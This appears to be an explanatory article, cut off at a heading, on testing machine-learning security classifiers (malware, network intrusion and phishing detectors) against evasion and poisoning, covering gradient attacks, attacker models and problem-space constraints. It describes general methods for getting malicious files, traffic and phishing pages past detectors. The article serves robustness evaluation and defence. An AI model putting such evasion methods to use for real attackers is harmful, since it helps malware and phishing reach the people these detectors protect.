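# Testing security classifiers against realistic attacks: attacker models, semantic constraints and inputs with little training data

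## How security classifiers work and how they are attacked

A security classifier is a learned model that labels objects such as program files, network traffic records, emails and web pages as malicious or benign. Antivirus products, network intrusion detection systems, spam filters and phishing detectors all use such models, usually alongside hand-written rules and lists of known threats. To build a classifier, engineers collect many objects whose labels they know, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its output matches those labels as closely as possible.

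People who write malware or send phishing mail have a strong incentive to look for inputs that a security classifier gets wrong. This makes the classifier harder to test than, say, a model that recognises bird species, because the inputs it receives next month will depend partly on what attackers learn about it. Any test of its robustness starts from its inputs and outputs.

### From object to alarm

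Large networks carry too much traffic for anyone to inspect every packet, so many organisations instead record *flows*, each of which summarises one exchange between two machines. *Temporal Analysis of NetFlow Datasets for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Luay, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025) lists the fields that NetFlow, the most common format, can include, such as the bytes and packets sent in each direction, the duration, the connection's control flags and the gaps between packets. For example, a password-guessing program might send a server 14 packets, with an average gap of 0.2 seconds between them, and receive 2,700 bytes in an exchange lasting 2.6 seconds. Those four numbers are typical features. CICFlowMeter, a widely used extraction tool, computes more than 80 features, according to *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025), and keeps separate counts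 for the two directions.

A program file is also reduced to numbers. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 3.2 million files, includes an example record for a fictitious Windows program. The program is 8,782,336 bytes long, imports functions such as CopyFileW from the system's libraries, and carries a self-signed certificate. Its main code section has an entropy of 6.29. Entropy measures how random the bytes look; the maximum is 8, and compressed or encrypted data come close to it. Because a model takes numbers as input, the first version of the benchmark, *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), hashes the name of each imported function to one of 1,024 positions in a list. The same name always gets the same position, but different names can share one, so the list loses a little information. The 2025 version turns each file into 2,568 numbers.

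That list of numbers is the *feature vector*, and the procedure that computes it is the *feature mapping*. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) writes the mapping as a function $\varphi$ that takes an object $z$ to a vector $x = \varphi(z)$. The *problem space* is the set of all real objects, and the *feature space* is the set of all vectors. The classifier works only on the vector, so anything the mapping leaves out, such as the text inside an encrypted packet, has no effect on the result.

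The model then turns the vector into a single number, the score. A neural network does this through layers of weighted sums. The EMBER models are tree ensembles, which consist of many small decision trees. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to the vector, such as whether the file size or entropy is above a certain value, and adds a small amount to the total. The first EMBER model had 100 trees, and the 2025 one has 500. A high score means that the vector resembles the malicious training examples more than the benign ones.

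The last step is to choose the *decision threshold*, the score at which the system raises an alarm. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, a comparison of four flow-based detectors, Zaro (2026) reserves 20,000 benign flows solely for setting the threshold and places it at the 99th percentile of their scores, so about 200 of them score above it. The password-guessing flow also raises an alarm if it scores above the threshold. Anderson and Roth give a threshold of 0.871 for the first EMBER model, so a file that scores 0.90 raises an alarm and one that scores 0.85 does not.

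### Detection rate and false positive rate

Two numbers describe a classifier at a given threshold. The *detection rate* (also true positive rate, or recall) is the share of malicious objects that cause an alarm. The *false positive rate* is the share of benign objects that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. At the threshold of 0.871, Anderson and Roth's model detects about 93% of the malicious test files with a false positive rate under 0.1%. If the operator tolerates a false positive rate of up to 1%, detection rises above 98%. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false positive rate. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) says both rates should come from the same detector, the same decision rule and the same evaluation set. Otherwise, a detector that misses more attacks can look like the better one.

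A false positive rate of 1% can also produce more false alarms than true ones when attacks are rare. The EMBER2024 test set has 303,000 benign and 303,000 malicious files, and the benchmark model detects 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. This gives about 3,000 false alarms and 286,000 true ones, but no real network has such a high share of malicious files. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) works through a case with one attack for every hundred benign objects, a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. The result is 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. The first row below shows this case, and the other rows apply the same arithmetic to rarer attacks.

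| Benign flows | Attacks | False positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1% | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

In the second row, an analyst using a classifier that is "99% accurate" in the ordinary sense opens about a hundred alarms to find one attack. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) says that researchers still have no clear idea how low the false alarm rate must be. For malware, Joyce and colleagues say that many tasks need a rate below 0.1%.

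The false positive rate also affects how easily a classifier can be evaded. An operator who wants fewer false alarms raises the threshold, so an attacker doesn't have to lower the score as far to evade detection. Attack results measured at different false positive rates are therefore not directly comparable, even if the tests were otherwise identical. The rate can change after the operator sets the threshold. When Zaro set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate on earlier benign traffic, the rate on later traffic from the same captures was 1.4% to 1.6%.

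### Evasion and poisoning

Attackers can interfere with a classifier during or after training, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) groups attacks on machine learning accordingly in its taxonomy. In *evasion*, which takes place after training, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters a malicious object so that the classifier accepts it as harmless. NIST describes a case involving a commercial phishing detector that examined images of web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to get past it, mostly by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring parts of the image.

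In *poisoning*, the attacker influences the training data before or during training so that the finished classifier makes errors the attacker wants. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, the attacker sends spam that contains long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter's owner correctly labels these messages as spam and trains on them. The filter then treats the ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail, until its users can no longer rely on it. Poisoning is hard to defend against partly because the labels can all be correct, as they are in this attack.

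### Adversarial examples, gradients and distances

Research on evasion centers on the *adversarial example*, an input that someone has changed, often only slightly, so that the model's output changes but a human still interprets the input the same way or it still serves its original purpose. Researchers studying linear spam filters described such inputs in 2004. In 2013, two groups, one led by Christian Szegedy and the other by Battista Biggio, independently found an efficient way to produce them using the gradient.

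The *gradient* of the score is a list with one entry per feature. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that feature increases slightly. If the entry for packet count is −2 and the entry for duration is 0.5, then a slightly higher packet count lowers the malicious score, and so does a slightly shorter duration. An attacker who can compute the gradient does not have to guess which features to change or in which direction, which saves a lot of searching when there are thousands of features.

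Large changes would make the exercise trivial, since anyone can replace a malicious vector with a benign one. Researchers therefore limit the size of the perturbation $\delta$, the list of changes to the features, and they measure its size with a *norm*. Three are common:

- L0 counts how many features changed at all.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
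- L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature.

A perturbation that changes one feature by 3, another by −4 and leaves the rest unchanged has an L0 size of 2, an L2 size of 5 and an L-infinity size of 4. An L-infinity limit allows a small change to every feature, while an L0 limit allows changes of any size to a few features. These comparisons require features that share a scale, since a change of 1 in a byte count is negligible but a change of 1 second in a packet gap may be large. Zaro takes logarithms and standardises each feature before measuring distances.

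*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) puts the gradient and the norm together. Write $s(x)$ for the malicious score and $\epsilon$ for the limit. In its L-infinity form, the attack repeats one step:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_k - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla s(x_k))\big)$$

The attacker starts from the original vector or a random point near it. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient $\nabla s$ and moves every feature by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the score. If this leaves a feature more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves it back to that limit. Zaro runs ten steps, while the Fast Gradient Sign Method, an older and weaker attack, takes only one. The attack succeeds if the final score is below the threshold.

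Gradient attacks such as PGD do not work directly on tree ensembles. A tree ensemble's score changes only when a feature crosses the threshold of one of its yes-or-no tests, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction. The failure of PGD run directly on a tree ensemble therefore does not show that the model is robust. Attackers can instead compute the perturbation on a neural network they trained themselves and hope that it also works on the target, or they can query the target repeatedly and keep the changes that lower its score. Zaro does both.

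The best-known defence is *adversarial training*. At each stage of training, the developer generates adversarial examples against the current model and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. This makes the model more resistant to the kinds of attack it was trained on, but training takes more computation and, as NIST notes, accuracy on unmodified inputs usually drops.

Image researchers usually summarize such an experiment with *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each of them within the limit. Security researchers more often report an *attack success rate*, the share of originally detected malicious samples that pass after modification. They need to state the denominator each time. Suppose a classifier detects 940 of 1,000 malicious files, and 235 of those 940 pass once modified. The attack success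 rate is 25%. An author who also counted the 60 files the classifier missed from the start, and divided by 1,000, would report 29.5%.

### Why images came first

Although evasion research began with spam, gradient methods were developed on images. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a field that had concentrated on standalone vision models and on attackers who make small, direct changes to pixels. This focus made sense because images suit gradient attacks. A pixel value can move up or down in steps too fine to notice, so the gradient applies almost directly. Each pixel can take any value from 0 to 255, regardless of the pixels around it. The pixel values fully define the image, so an attacker can save the output of PGD as a real picture. Keeping the norm of the change small also makes sense for images, because a picture that differs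 from the original by a tiny amount per pixel looks the same to a person.

None of this carries over to files and traffic without further argument. The feature mapping turns an object into a vector, and Pierazzi and colleagues point out that for software there is generally no clear way to turn a vector back into an object. Features also depend on one another. Fourteen packets with an average gap of 0.2 seconds take 2.6 seconds to send, so the sender cannot double the gap and keep both the packet count and the duration. The attacker also cannot set some features, such as the size of the server's reply. Yet plain PGD treats every entry of the vector as independently adjustable. In 2020, Evtimov and colleagues thought it unclear how the standard image setting applied to models in other domains. When an attack in feature space produces a vector that a security classifier passes, it remains to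 be shown that a file or flow with that vector exists, that the attacker could have made it, and that it would still do what the attacker needs.

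## The attacker model: goals, knowledge, access and resources

Which files or network flows an attacker could produce depends on who the attacker is. The administrator of a company's intrusion detector can do things to it that a stranger on the internet cannot, so anyone who tests the detector has to say which of them the test imitates. An *attacker model*, also called a threat model, states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, possible actions and resources. Without it, readers cannot tell what kind of attacker a reported attack success rate applies to.

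### The parts of an attacker model

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. NIST's 2025 taxonomy distinguishes three goals for attacks on classifiers. An *availability breakdown* makes the system useless to everyone, as in the spam attack that led a filter to block legitimate mail. An *integrity violation* is a wrong answer in the attacker's favour, such as a password-guessing flow that raises no alarm. This category includes evasion. A *privacy compromise* reveals something about the training data or the model. Real attackers usually want more than a wrong label. A phisher, for example, needs a page that both passes the detector and convinces the person who opens it.

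For knowledge and access, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, name five elements of the target over which an attacker may have some power:

- Training data. The attacker has no access, read access or write access. Read access helps in building a similar detector, and write access makes poisoning possible.
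- Feature set. The attacker knows none, some or all of the features.
- Detection model. The attacker knows nothing, something or everything about the trained model, including where it draws the line between malicious and benign.
- Oracle. The attacker can see the detector's answer to an input never, a limited number of times or without limit.
- Manipulation depth. The attacker changes either the traffic itself, in the problem space, or the feature vector.

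They then ask how hard each power is to get for an attacker who already controls at least one machine inside the monitored network and wants to stay unnoticed. Even this attacker will rarely reach the training data or the trained model. A company that builds its own detector keeps both on machines that few others can contact, and a company that buys one may never see either, because the vendor holds them. The detector's output is also hard to get, since alerts go to an administrator's console. The features are easier to learn, because every network detector works on packets or on records computed from them, and an expert can guess that they probably include duration and byte counts. The most realistic attacker in this account changes real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data. This ranking is based on how organisations usually deploy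 detectors and is not supported by incident counts.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, are more doubtful about the features. An attacker who guesses that duration matters still does not know how the detector rescales it, or whether the developers dropped it when they selected features. A defender can also deliberately choose features that are hard to change from outside. They add that many papers describe an attack as black-box while giving the attacker the target's exact feature set.

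The five elements leave out *resources*, which include money, computing power, skill, working hours and the risk of discovery that the attacker will accept. A 2021 phishing contest shows why an attacker model should list these separately. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by a different group with the same first author, draws on the contest's records. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same in a browser but passed seven detectors. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team used the fewest queries, but its two members made their last submission on day 42, while the person who came third, with 608 queries, had finished on day 12. The winners spent part of that time waiting to see what others did, so 42 days overstates their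 labour. Their method still depended on detailed knowledge of web pages, whereas the team with almost 10,000 queries had automated its queries and probably spent little human effort.

### Assumptions that authors often run together

A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters but may still be able to change very little of the input. In the password-guessing flow from the previous section, an attacker with a full copy of the detector could compute that a smaller reply from the server would lower the score, but would have no way to make the server send one. Conversely, malware that took over the program that computes the features could write any feature vector without knowing the model's weights.

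Experiments that run PGD on feature vectors usually give the attacker both perfect knowledge and the power to set every feature, so when an attack succeeds, it is unclear which was responsible. *SpacePhish Description and Resources*, the project page of a study on phishing websites, reports that changes in feature space did more damage than changes to the pages, but that an attacker must compromise the detector to make feature-space changes. A cleaner design gives the attacker full knowledge but lets it change only what a real sender controls.

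Query access is also different from label feedback. Anyone who can send traffic into a monitored network can submit inputs to its detector, but they don't normally see its output. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues find three situations in which an attacker could observe it. The company may block detected traffic automatically, so that the attacker sees which connections get through. To interpret this correctly, the attacker must know that this detector controls the blocking. The attacker may also gain access to the detector's logs or console, which is unlikely. Or the attacker may buy the same commercial product and test it privately, without knowing how the target has configured its own copy.

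Attackers can get feedback much more easily when the detector runs on the user's machine. In a 2016 case, researchers studied the phishing filter built into Google Chrome. They could load as many pages as they liked and see at once whether the browser raised a warning. From this they worked out the algorithm and the most important features, and disguised a page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. The form and timing of the feedback matter too. A numerical score shows whether a change helped a little, which a yes or no does not, and a block that arrives three days later may have some other cause.

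The two ways of attacking without the target's gradient need different access. A *query attack* repeatedly tries variants on the target and depends on its answers. A *transfer attack* computes the change on a separate model, called a surrogate. It needs no answers from the target, but it does need suitable data and a good guess at the features. elShehaby and Matrawy discuss a 2023 transfer attack on botnet detectors, in which infected machines supposedly collect the data by listening to network traffic. They object that the attacker is given half of the target's training set, far more labelled data than such listening would yield. Some attacks combine the two methods and use the target's answers to label the surrogate's training data. Reports of such attacks should count those queries, even if the final object passes at the first attempt.

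### One detector and three attackers

Suppose a company buys a flow-based detector and runs it at the border of its network. The vendor trains the model, and alarms go to the company's security team. The table applies the elements above to three attackers.

| | Outsider guessing passwords | Infected office computer | Insider on the security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No access | No access, but can record some local traffic | Usually no access, since the vendor holds it |
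| Features | Guesses from public tools and datasets | The same guesses | Manuals and alarm records |
| Trained model | Unknown | Unknown | Usually unknown |
| Detector's answer | Only through automatic blocking | Only through automatic blocking, but easier to check | Visible on the console |
| What can change | The outsider's own packets | Both directions of traffic to a server the attacker runs | The same, and perhaps the detector's rules |
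| Main risk | A blocked address | Loss of the infected machine | Identification |

An attacker who controls an infected computer inside the network can alter traffic features that an outsider cannot. elShehaby and Matrawy list the features of return traffic, such as the number of bytes that come back, among those an attacker cannot alter, because the receiving system determines them. This is true for an outsider who guesses passwords on the company's server, but not when an infected computer reports to a server run by the attacker, who then controls both sides of the conversation. Holding the return features fixed is therefore reasonable in a test of the outsider, but it makes a test of the infected computer too easy for the detector.

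Two attacks from 2019 show how much this second attacker might achieve. In the first, the attacker knew some of the features, got no feedback and modified the traffic itself, and the detection rate fell from 99.9% to 70%. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues consider this attack fully realistic. In the second, a program learned by trial and error how to add redundant data to botnet traffic, and it evaded the detector in almost 80% of cases after dozens of queries. They consider the second attack realistic but less feasible, because the attacker has to see the detector's output. A few dozen queries would probably not cause enough alarms for the staff to inspect the machine.

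An insider does not necessarily have white-box knowledge. Customers of a commercial detector often cannot inspect its parameters, so an analyst may read every alarm and still be unable to compute a gradient. If the company built the detector itself, the analyst might also have the model. An insider who can modify the detector has little use for evasion because, as both papers on intrusion detection point out, someone in full control of the defence can reach the same goal by simpler and more reliable means. The insider worth testing against can read alarms but change nothing, and perhaps passes the information to someone outside.

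### What is known of real attackers

The best evidence on attackers' methods comes from the 100 altered phishing pages mentioned in the previous section. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues found them in the commercial detector's records for July 2022. That month the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and sent 9,174 to human analysts because its score was inconclusive. Attackers had changed the style of the company name in 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo in 23 and left the name out in 16, and many pages combined several tricks. Tricks like these don't require computing gradients, and phishers have used them against text-recognition software for decades.

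The authors admit that they cannot prove how a given page was made. The sample also contains only pages about which the detector was unsure, so the analysts would never have seen an adversarial example good enough to receive a confidently benign score. The study therefore shows that crude methods are common and partly effective, but it cannot rule out sophisticated ones. A search of the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports, returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". This search has the same weakness, because victims can only report the attacks they notice.

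Real attackers also face more than one model. The same paper describes Facebook's four-layer defence against spam, which checks whether a program is carrying out the action, whether the account is legitimate, whether it behaves like a normal user, and only then whether the content breaks the rules. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, and the system may respond to the same post in different ways. An attack success rate for the content classifier alone would therefore overstate the attacker's chances against the whole system.

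*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the access that researchers assume outsiders have with what 271 people who work with AI in industry reported in a survey. Almost a third (32.8%) said that third parties could both query their model and see its outputs, and 25.1% allowed no outside access to data, queries, outputs or model. Another 7.4% accepted queries without showing the result, as most network detectors do. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion, but 34.6% gave the access needed for evasion that doesn't require knowledge of the model.

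The survey also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that published attacks need. Of 11 black-box evasion attacks, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range, and most systems that accepted queries at all allowed either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. However, an attack that needs 500 queries also works where there is no limit, and 28.8% of respondents allowed at least 100, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. The share of models that outsiders cannot query is less certain, because Grosse and colleagues give it as 48.1% in one place and 36.5% in another. Only 13.7% of the participants' companies were in cybersecurity, so the numbers describe industrial AI in general and may be quite different for malware or intrusion detectors.

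Newer publications have not added much direct evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, but cites earlier work by Apruzzese and co-authors for this. Language models could still change how much effort attacks require. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the optimisation behind an adversarial example takes little effort, and that the greater effort lies in building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. A language model that rewrites phishing pages or scripts in many different ways could do some of that work, but would not by itself give the attacker the target's gradients, training data or a view of its alarms. A tester therefore has good reason to assume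 that an attacker using a language model can produce more variants with less human labour, but needs separate evidence before assuming more knowledge or feedback.

### The dispute over white-box tests

Researchers disagree about whether security classifiers should be tested against white-box gradient attacks. The case against testing is strongest for network detectors. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, real attackers have no access to a deployed model's gradients, outsiders cannot query it, and its features constrain one another too tightly for an attacker to optimise them freely. Defences against such attacks are expensive, so a company that installs them may be spending money to prevent attacks that do not occur.

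elShehaby and Matrawy, whose latest draft dates from March 2026, add that the target moves. They trained three detectors on a public dataset of network traffic and retrained them daily on a random mix of old and new data. They then attacked each detector with PGD and two related methods, using gradients from the first day. On that day performance dropped sharply. One day later, against the retrained models, the same gradients left accuracy above 90% for all three, and it was stable on the day after. The retraining data contained no adversarial examples, so the improvement came from the ordinary updates.

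This result is useful but narrow. It covers three days of one dataset, recorded in 2018 from scripted scenarios, and the model may change less between updates on a network where traffic varies little from day to day. The authors also perturbed the whole test set, including benign flows, and reported overall accuracy, which does not show how many malicious flows got through. They note that some adversarial examples still work after an update, and that an update can make a previously safe input vulnerable.

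Supporters of worst-case tests reply that secrecy is a poor foundation for security. Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A classifier's parameters are hard to protect as one would protect a key. Employees leave, vendors sell the same product to many customers, and companies sometimes publish the model, as happened with the file-type model in Gmail's malware scanning. An evaluation based on what attackers know one year may be out of date the next, but a detector that withstood a strong attack with full knowledge should also withstand weaker attackers who can make the same changes.

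*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection that real attackers do not compute gradients. An attacker could instead try random changes, keep the best and repeat, which is the same search without a gradient to guide it. This weakens the objection, but it assumes that an attacker would work this way. The attacker would also need some way to tell which change was best, which requires a surrogate or a private copy if the detector returns no answer.

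An attacker who gets no feedback can only make changes blindly. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* calls such changes the most practical attacks on network detectors because they are trivial to generate. elShehaby and Matrawy warn that they can make malicious flows easier to detect. For phishing, *SpacePhish Description and Resources* reports that easy changes made with almost no knowledge of the detector caused small but statistically significant losses in performance. The same kind of changes sometimes reduced the confidence of the detectors from the phishing contest by more than 50%.

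The two sides mostly answer different questions. An operator deciding what to fix this month needs to know what likely attackers can do, while a researcher who claims that a detector is robust needs to know what happens when attackers are luckier and better informed. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues accept attackers with perfect knowledge as a legitimate assumption in research, and ask only that researchers also consider how likely an attack is and what it costs. An evaluation can serve both purposes if it keeps the permitted changes fixed and varies the attacker's knowledge. Suppose an attacker can change only packet timing and size, and a detector catches 85% of malicious flows after changes made without knowledge of the model, but 40% after changes computed from its gradients. The gap of 45 percentage points shows how much the operator depends on keeping the model secret.

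### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An *adaptive attacker* knows that a particular defence is in place and designs the attack around it. A test without an adaptive attacker can be badly misleading, even if it is described as white-box. The standard example comes from image classification. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and circumvented seven of them.

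Many of these defences had made the gradient useless without making the model robust. Suppose a developer rounds every feature to the nearest ten before it reaches the model. A small change to a feature usually has no effect on the score, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. The model behind the rounding step is as easy to fool as before. An attacker who knows about the step can ignore it when computing the gradient, use the result to choose a direction, and then test the changed input on the complete system. *Obfuscated Gradients* developed three techniques of this general sort, one for each way a defence had spoiled the gradient.

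Security classifiers have had less of this scrutiny. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues collected 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used image data and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. In a 2020 position paper on phishing, Panum, Hageman and colleagues observed that evaluations with excellent detection rates often do not account for attackers who change their behaviour to avoid detection.

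Daily retraining should also be tested against an adaptive attacker. elShehaby and Matrawy reused gradients that were one or two days old, as an attacker might who hadn't considered that the model could change. An attacker who expected updates could look for input changes that fool models trained on several different days and hope that they also fool the next one. This attack might still fail, but their experiment does not test it.

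### What a report must state

Labels such as "white-box" are too vague to describe an attacker. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues found papers in which a white-box attacker knows the training data and others in which the attacker does not, while a third group used "gray-box" for nearly the same knowledge that others called white-box. One paper gave its black-box attacker "no access to the target model" and, in the same sentence, access through a programming interface. They recommend dropping the box terms and stating separately, for each component, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero. NIST's taxonomy keeps white-box, gray-box and black-box as broad categories of knowledge, and treats capabilities such as query access and control over training data, test data, the model or its source code as separate matters. The NIST terms work well as headings, provided that the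 author fills in the details:

- the goal, the event that counts as success, and whether the attacker has to fool one model or the complete system;
- the stage of the attack, which is either training or deployment;
- what the attacker knows about the training data, the feature mapping, the model, the decision threshold and any defence, and how old this information is;
- the number of queries, the form of each answer and the delay before it arrives, including any queries used to build a surrogate;
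- which parts of the object the attacker can change, and whether the experiment changed real objects or only their vectors;
- the people, working time, computing power and money that the attack requires, and the amount of suspicious activity the attacker can risk.

For the infected office computer, the statement might read as follows. The attacker wants to send data out of the network without raising an alarm, which is an integrity violation at deployment. The attacker knows that the detector uses flow records and that the vendor retrains it every week, and guesses ten common features, but does not know the model, its threshold or its training data. The attacker can change the timing, size and number of packets in both directions between the infected computer and one outside server. The only feedback is that a blocked connection fails, and the attacker gives up after 20 failures. The attacker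 is one person with two weeks and an ordinary computer. All success rates refer to real traffic sent through the complete detector.

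## Which changes leave a working attack

An attacker model defines what the attacker can change, but many of the permitted changes ruin the attack. For example, deleting the code that a classifier recognises may leave a program that does nothing. Testers therefore need *semantic constraints*, which are the conditions a changed object must meet to exist, work and still do what the attacker needs. The *feasible set* contains every object that the modelled attacker can produce from a given object under these constraints. An object outside this set is not a successful evasion, whatever score the classifier gives it.

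### Four conditions on a changed object

Pierazzi and colleagues describe four kinds of constraint for evasion attacks on real objects. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) published an extended journal version of the paper under the same title.

- *Available transformations* are the edits the attacker can make automatically. Someone who has a malicious program but not its source code may be able to add code safely but not remove any.
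- *Preserved semantics* means that the changed object still does what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so a tester has to settle for a list of tests that both versions must pass.
- *Plausibility* means that a person who inspects the object finds nothing odd about it. This often takes human judges. Researchers who disguised the authorship of source code, for instance, asked developers whether the result looked as if a person had written it.
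- *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the change survives any cleaning the defender does before the classifier sees the object, such as removing code that can never run. Traces that give a change away are called artifacts, and some researchers name this constraint *absent artifacts*.

An attack can satisfy one of these requirements and fail another. In an earlier attack on Android malware detectors, researchers added single lines to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. The app worked as before, but a defender could look for permissions that no code uses and delete them. In an attack on Windows detectors, the added function calls did nothing, so a filter could remove them from the record before classification. Researchers who altered malicious PDF files found afterwards that the classifier had used the presence of font objects to judge whether a file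 was malicious. Such a feature is easy to exploit but also among the first things a developer will fix, so an attack that depends on it is little evidence of how the next version of the model will perform.

### From the vector back to the object

These constraints matter largely because an attacker usually can't reverse the feature mapping $\varphi$ to turn any feature vector into a file. Some objects share a vector, as when two function names hash to the same position. Some vectors match no object, such as one whose packet count, average gap and duration are inconsistent.

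This problem is milder for images. The features inside a neural network do not determine a unique picture, but they change smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels to find which ones to alter. By contrast, a feature such as "this app requests access to the camera" is either 0 or 1, so there is no gradient to follow from the feature back to the file. The attacker has to search among real edits instead, either by trying random ones and learning from the results or by using the feature-space gradient as a rough guide to the next edit.

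Real edits also change features the attacker did not intend to change, called *side-effect features*. Suppose a classifier adds up one weight for each feature present in an app, and a function call common in benign apps has a weight of −0.8. Code that makes this call also needs a library, with a weight of 0.3, and a permission, with a weight of 0.6. An attacker following the gradient would add the call, but adding working code for it raises the malicious score by 0.1. In an app that already has the permission, the same code would lower the score by 0.5.

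Side effects don't follow the gradient in any particular direction, so they can help or hurt the attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues note that if the attacker has already found the most benign-looking vector that the feature constraints allow, the real object made from it will look no more benign than the vector did. A vector that barely crosses the decision threshold can end up on either side of it after being turned into a real object.

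### The attack as an optimisation problem

With these pieces, the attacker's task becomes a search for the best sequence of edits. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\min_{\mathbf{T} \in \mathcal{T}} \; f\big(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))\big)$$

subject to

$$b_\tau(\mathbf{T}(z)) = b_\tau(z), \qquad \pi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = 1, \qquad A(\mathbf{T}(z)) = \mathbf{T}(z)$$

for every $\tau$ in $\Upsilon$, every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $A$ in $\Lambda$.

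| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $z$ | The original malicious object, with feature vector $x = \varphi(z)$ |
| $\mathbf{T}$ | A sequence of edits, so that $\mathbf{T}(z)$ is the changed object |
| $\mathcal{T}$ | The available transformations |
| $f$ | The score for "malicious" minus the score for "benign" |
| $\Upsilon$ and $\tau$ | The suite of behaviour tests, and one test from it |
| $b_\tau(z)$ | What $z$ does in test $\tau$ |
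| $\Pi$ and $\pi$ | The plausibility checks, and one check, which returns 1 for a pass |
| $\Lambda$ and $A$ | The expected preprocessing steps, and one such step |

The attack succeeds if $f$ falls below zero, and an attacker who wants a safety margin can demand a lower value. The last condition states that preprocessing leaves the changed object as it is. The vector the classifier finally receives is

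$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

where $\delta^*$ is the change the attacker wanted and $\eta$ contains the side effects. Nobody can usually calculate $\eta$ in advance from a formula, because it depends on how the edits interact with the particular object.

Two more symbols help compare this problem with an ordinary feature-space attack: $\Gamma$ for all four constraints on real objects, and $\Omega$ for the limits they imply on the feature vector. $\Omega$ is never stricter than $\Gamma$. For example, if the classifier does not measure size, $\Omega$ cannot include a requirement that a program be about as large as ordinary programs.

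### A necessary and a sufficient condition

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about when an attack on a real object exists. The first is that a feature-space attack satisfying $\Omega$ is a necessary condition. Any valid sequence of edits that gets the object past the classifier changes its feature vector $x$ by some amount $\delta$. Because $\Omega$ allows every feature change that valid edits can produce, it allows $\delta$, so $x + \delta$ is a feature-space attack that satisfies $\Omega$.

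A defender can use this as a test, because ruling out all feature-space attacks under $\Omega$ also rules out every attack on real objects that meets the constraints. This requires a proof or an exhaustive search. A failed PGD search is not enough, because PGD may stop at a poor solution while a better one exists elsewhere.

The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. An attack on the real object exists if there is a feature-space attack under $\Omega$ and the attacker can make every feature change that $\Omega$ allows through a valid sequence of edits that leaves no side effects. The attacker finds a feature vector that evades the classifier, then edits the object to change each feature by the amount needed to reach exactly that vector, without affecting the others.

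For an attack to exist, the attacker only needs to be able to realise one evasive vector. The theorem requires that all of them be realisable because an attacker may not know which edits lead to that one vector. This stronger condition roughly holds for images but usually not for programs or network flows. When it holds for only some features, the attacker can restrict the search to those. For most security classifiers, then, a feature-space attack doesn't establish that a working attack exists, and someone has to try to build the object to find out.

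### The Android experiment

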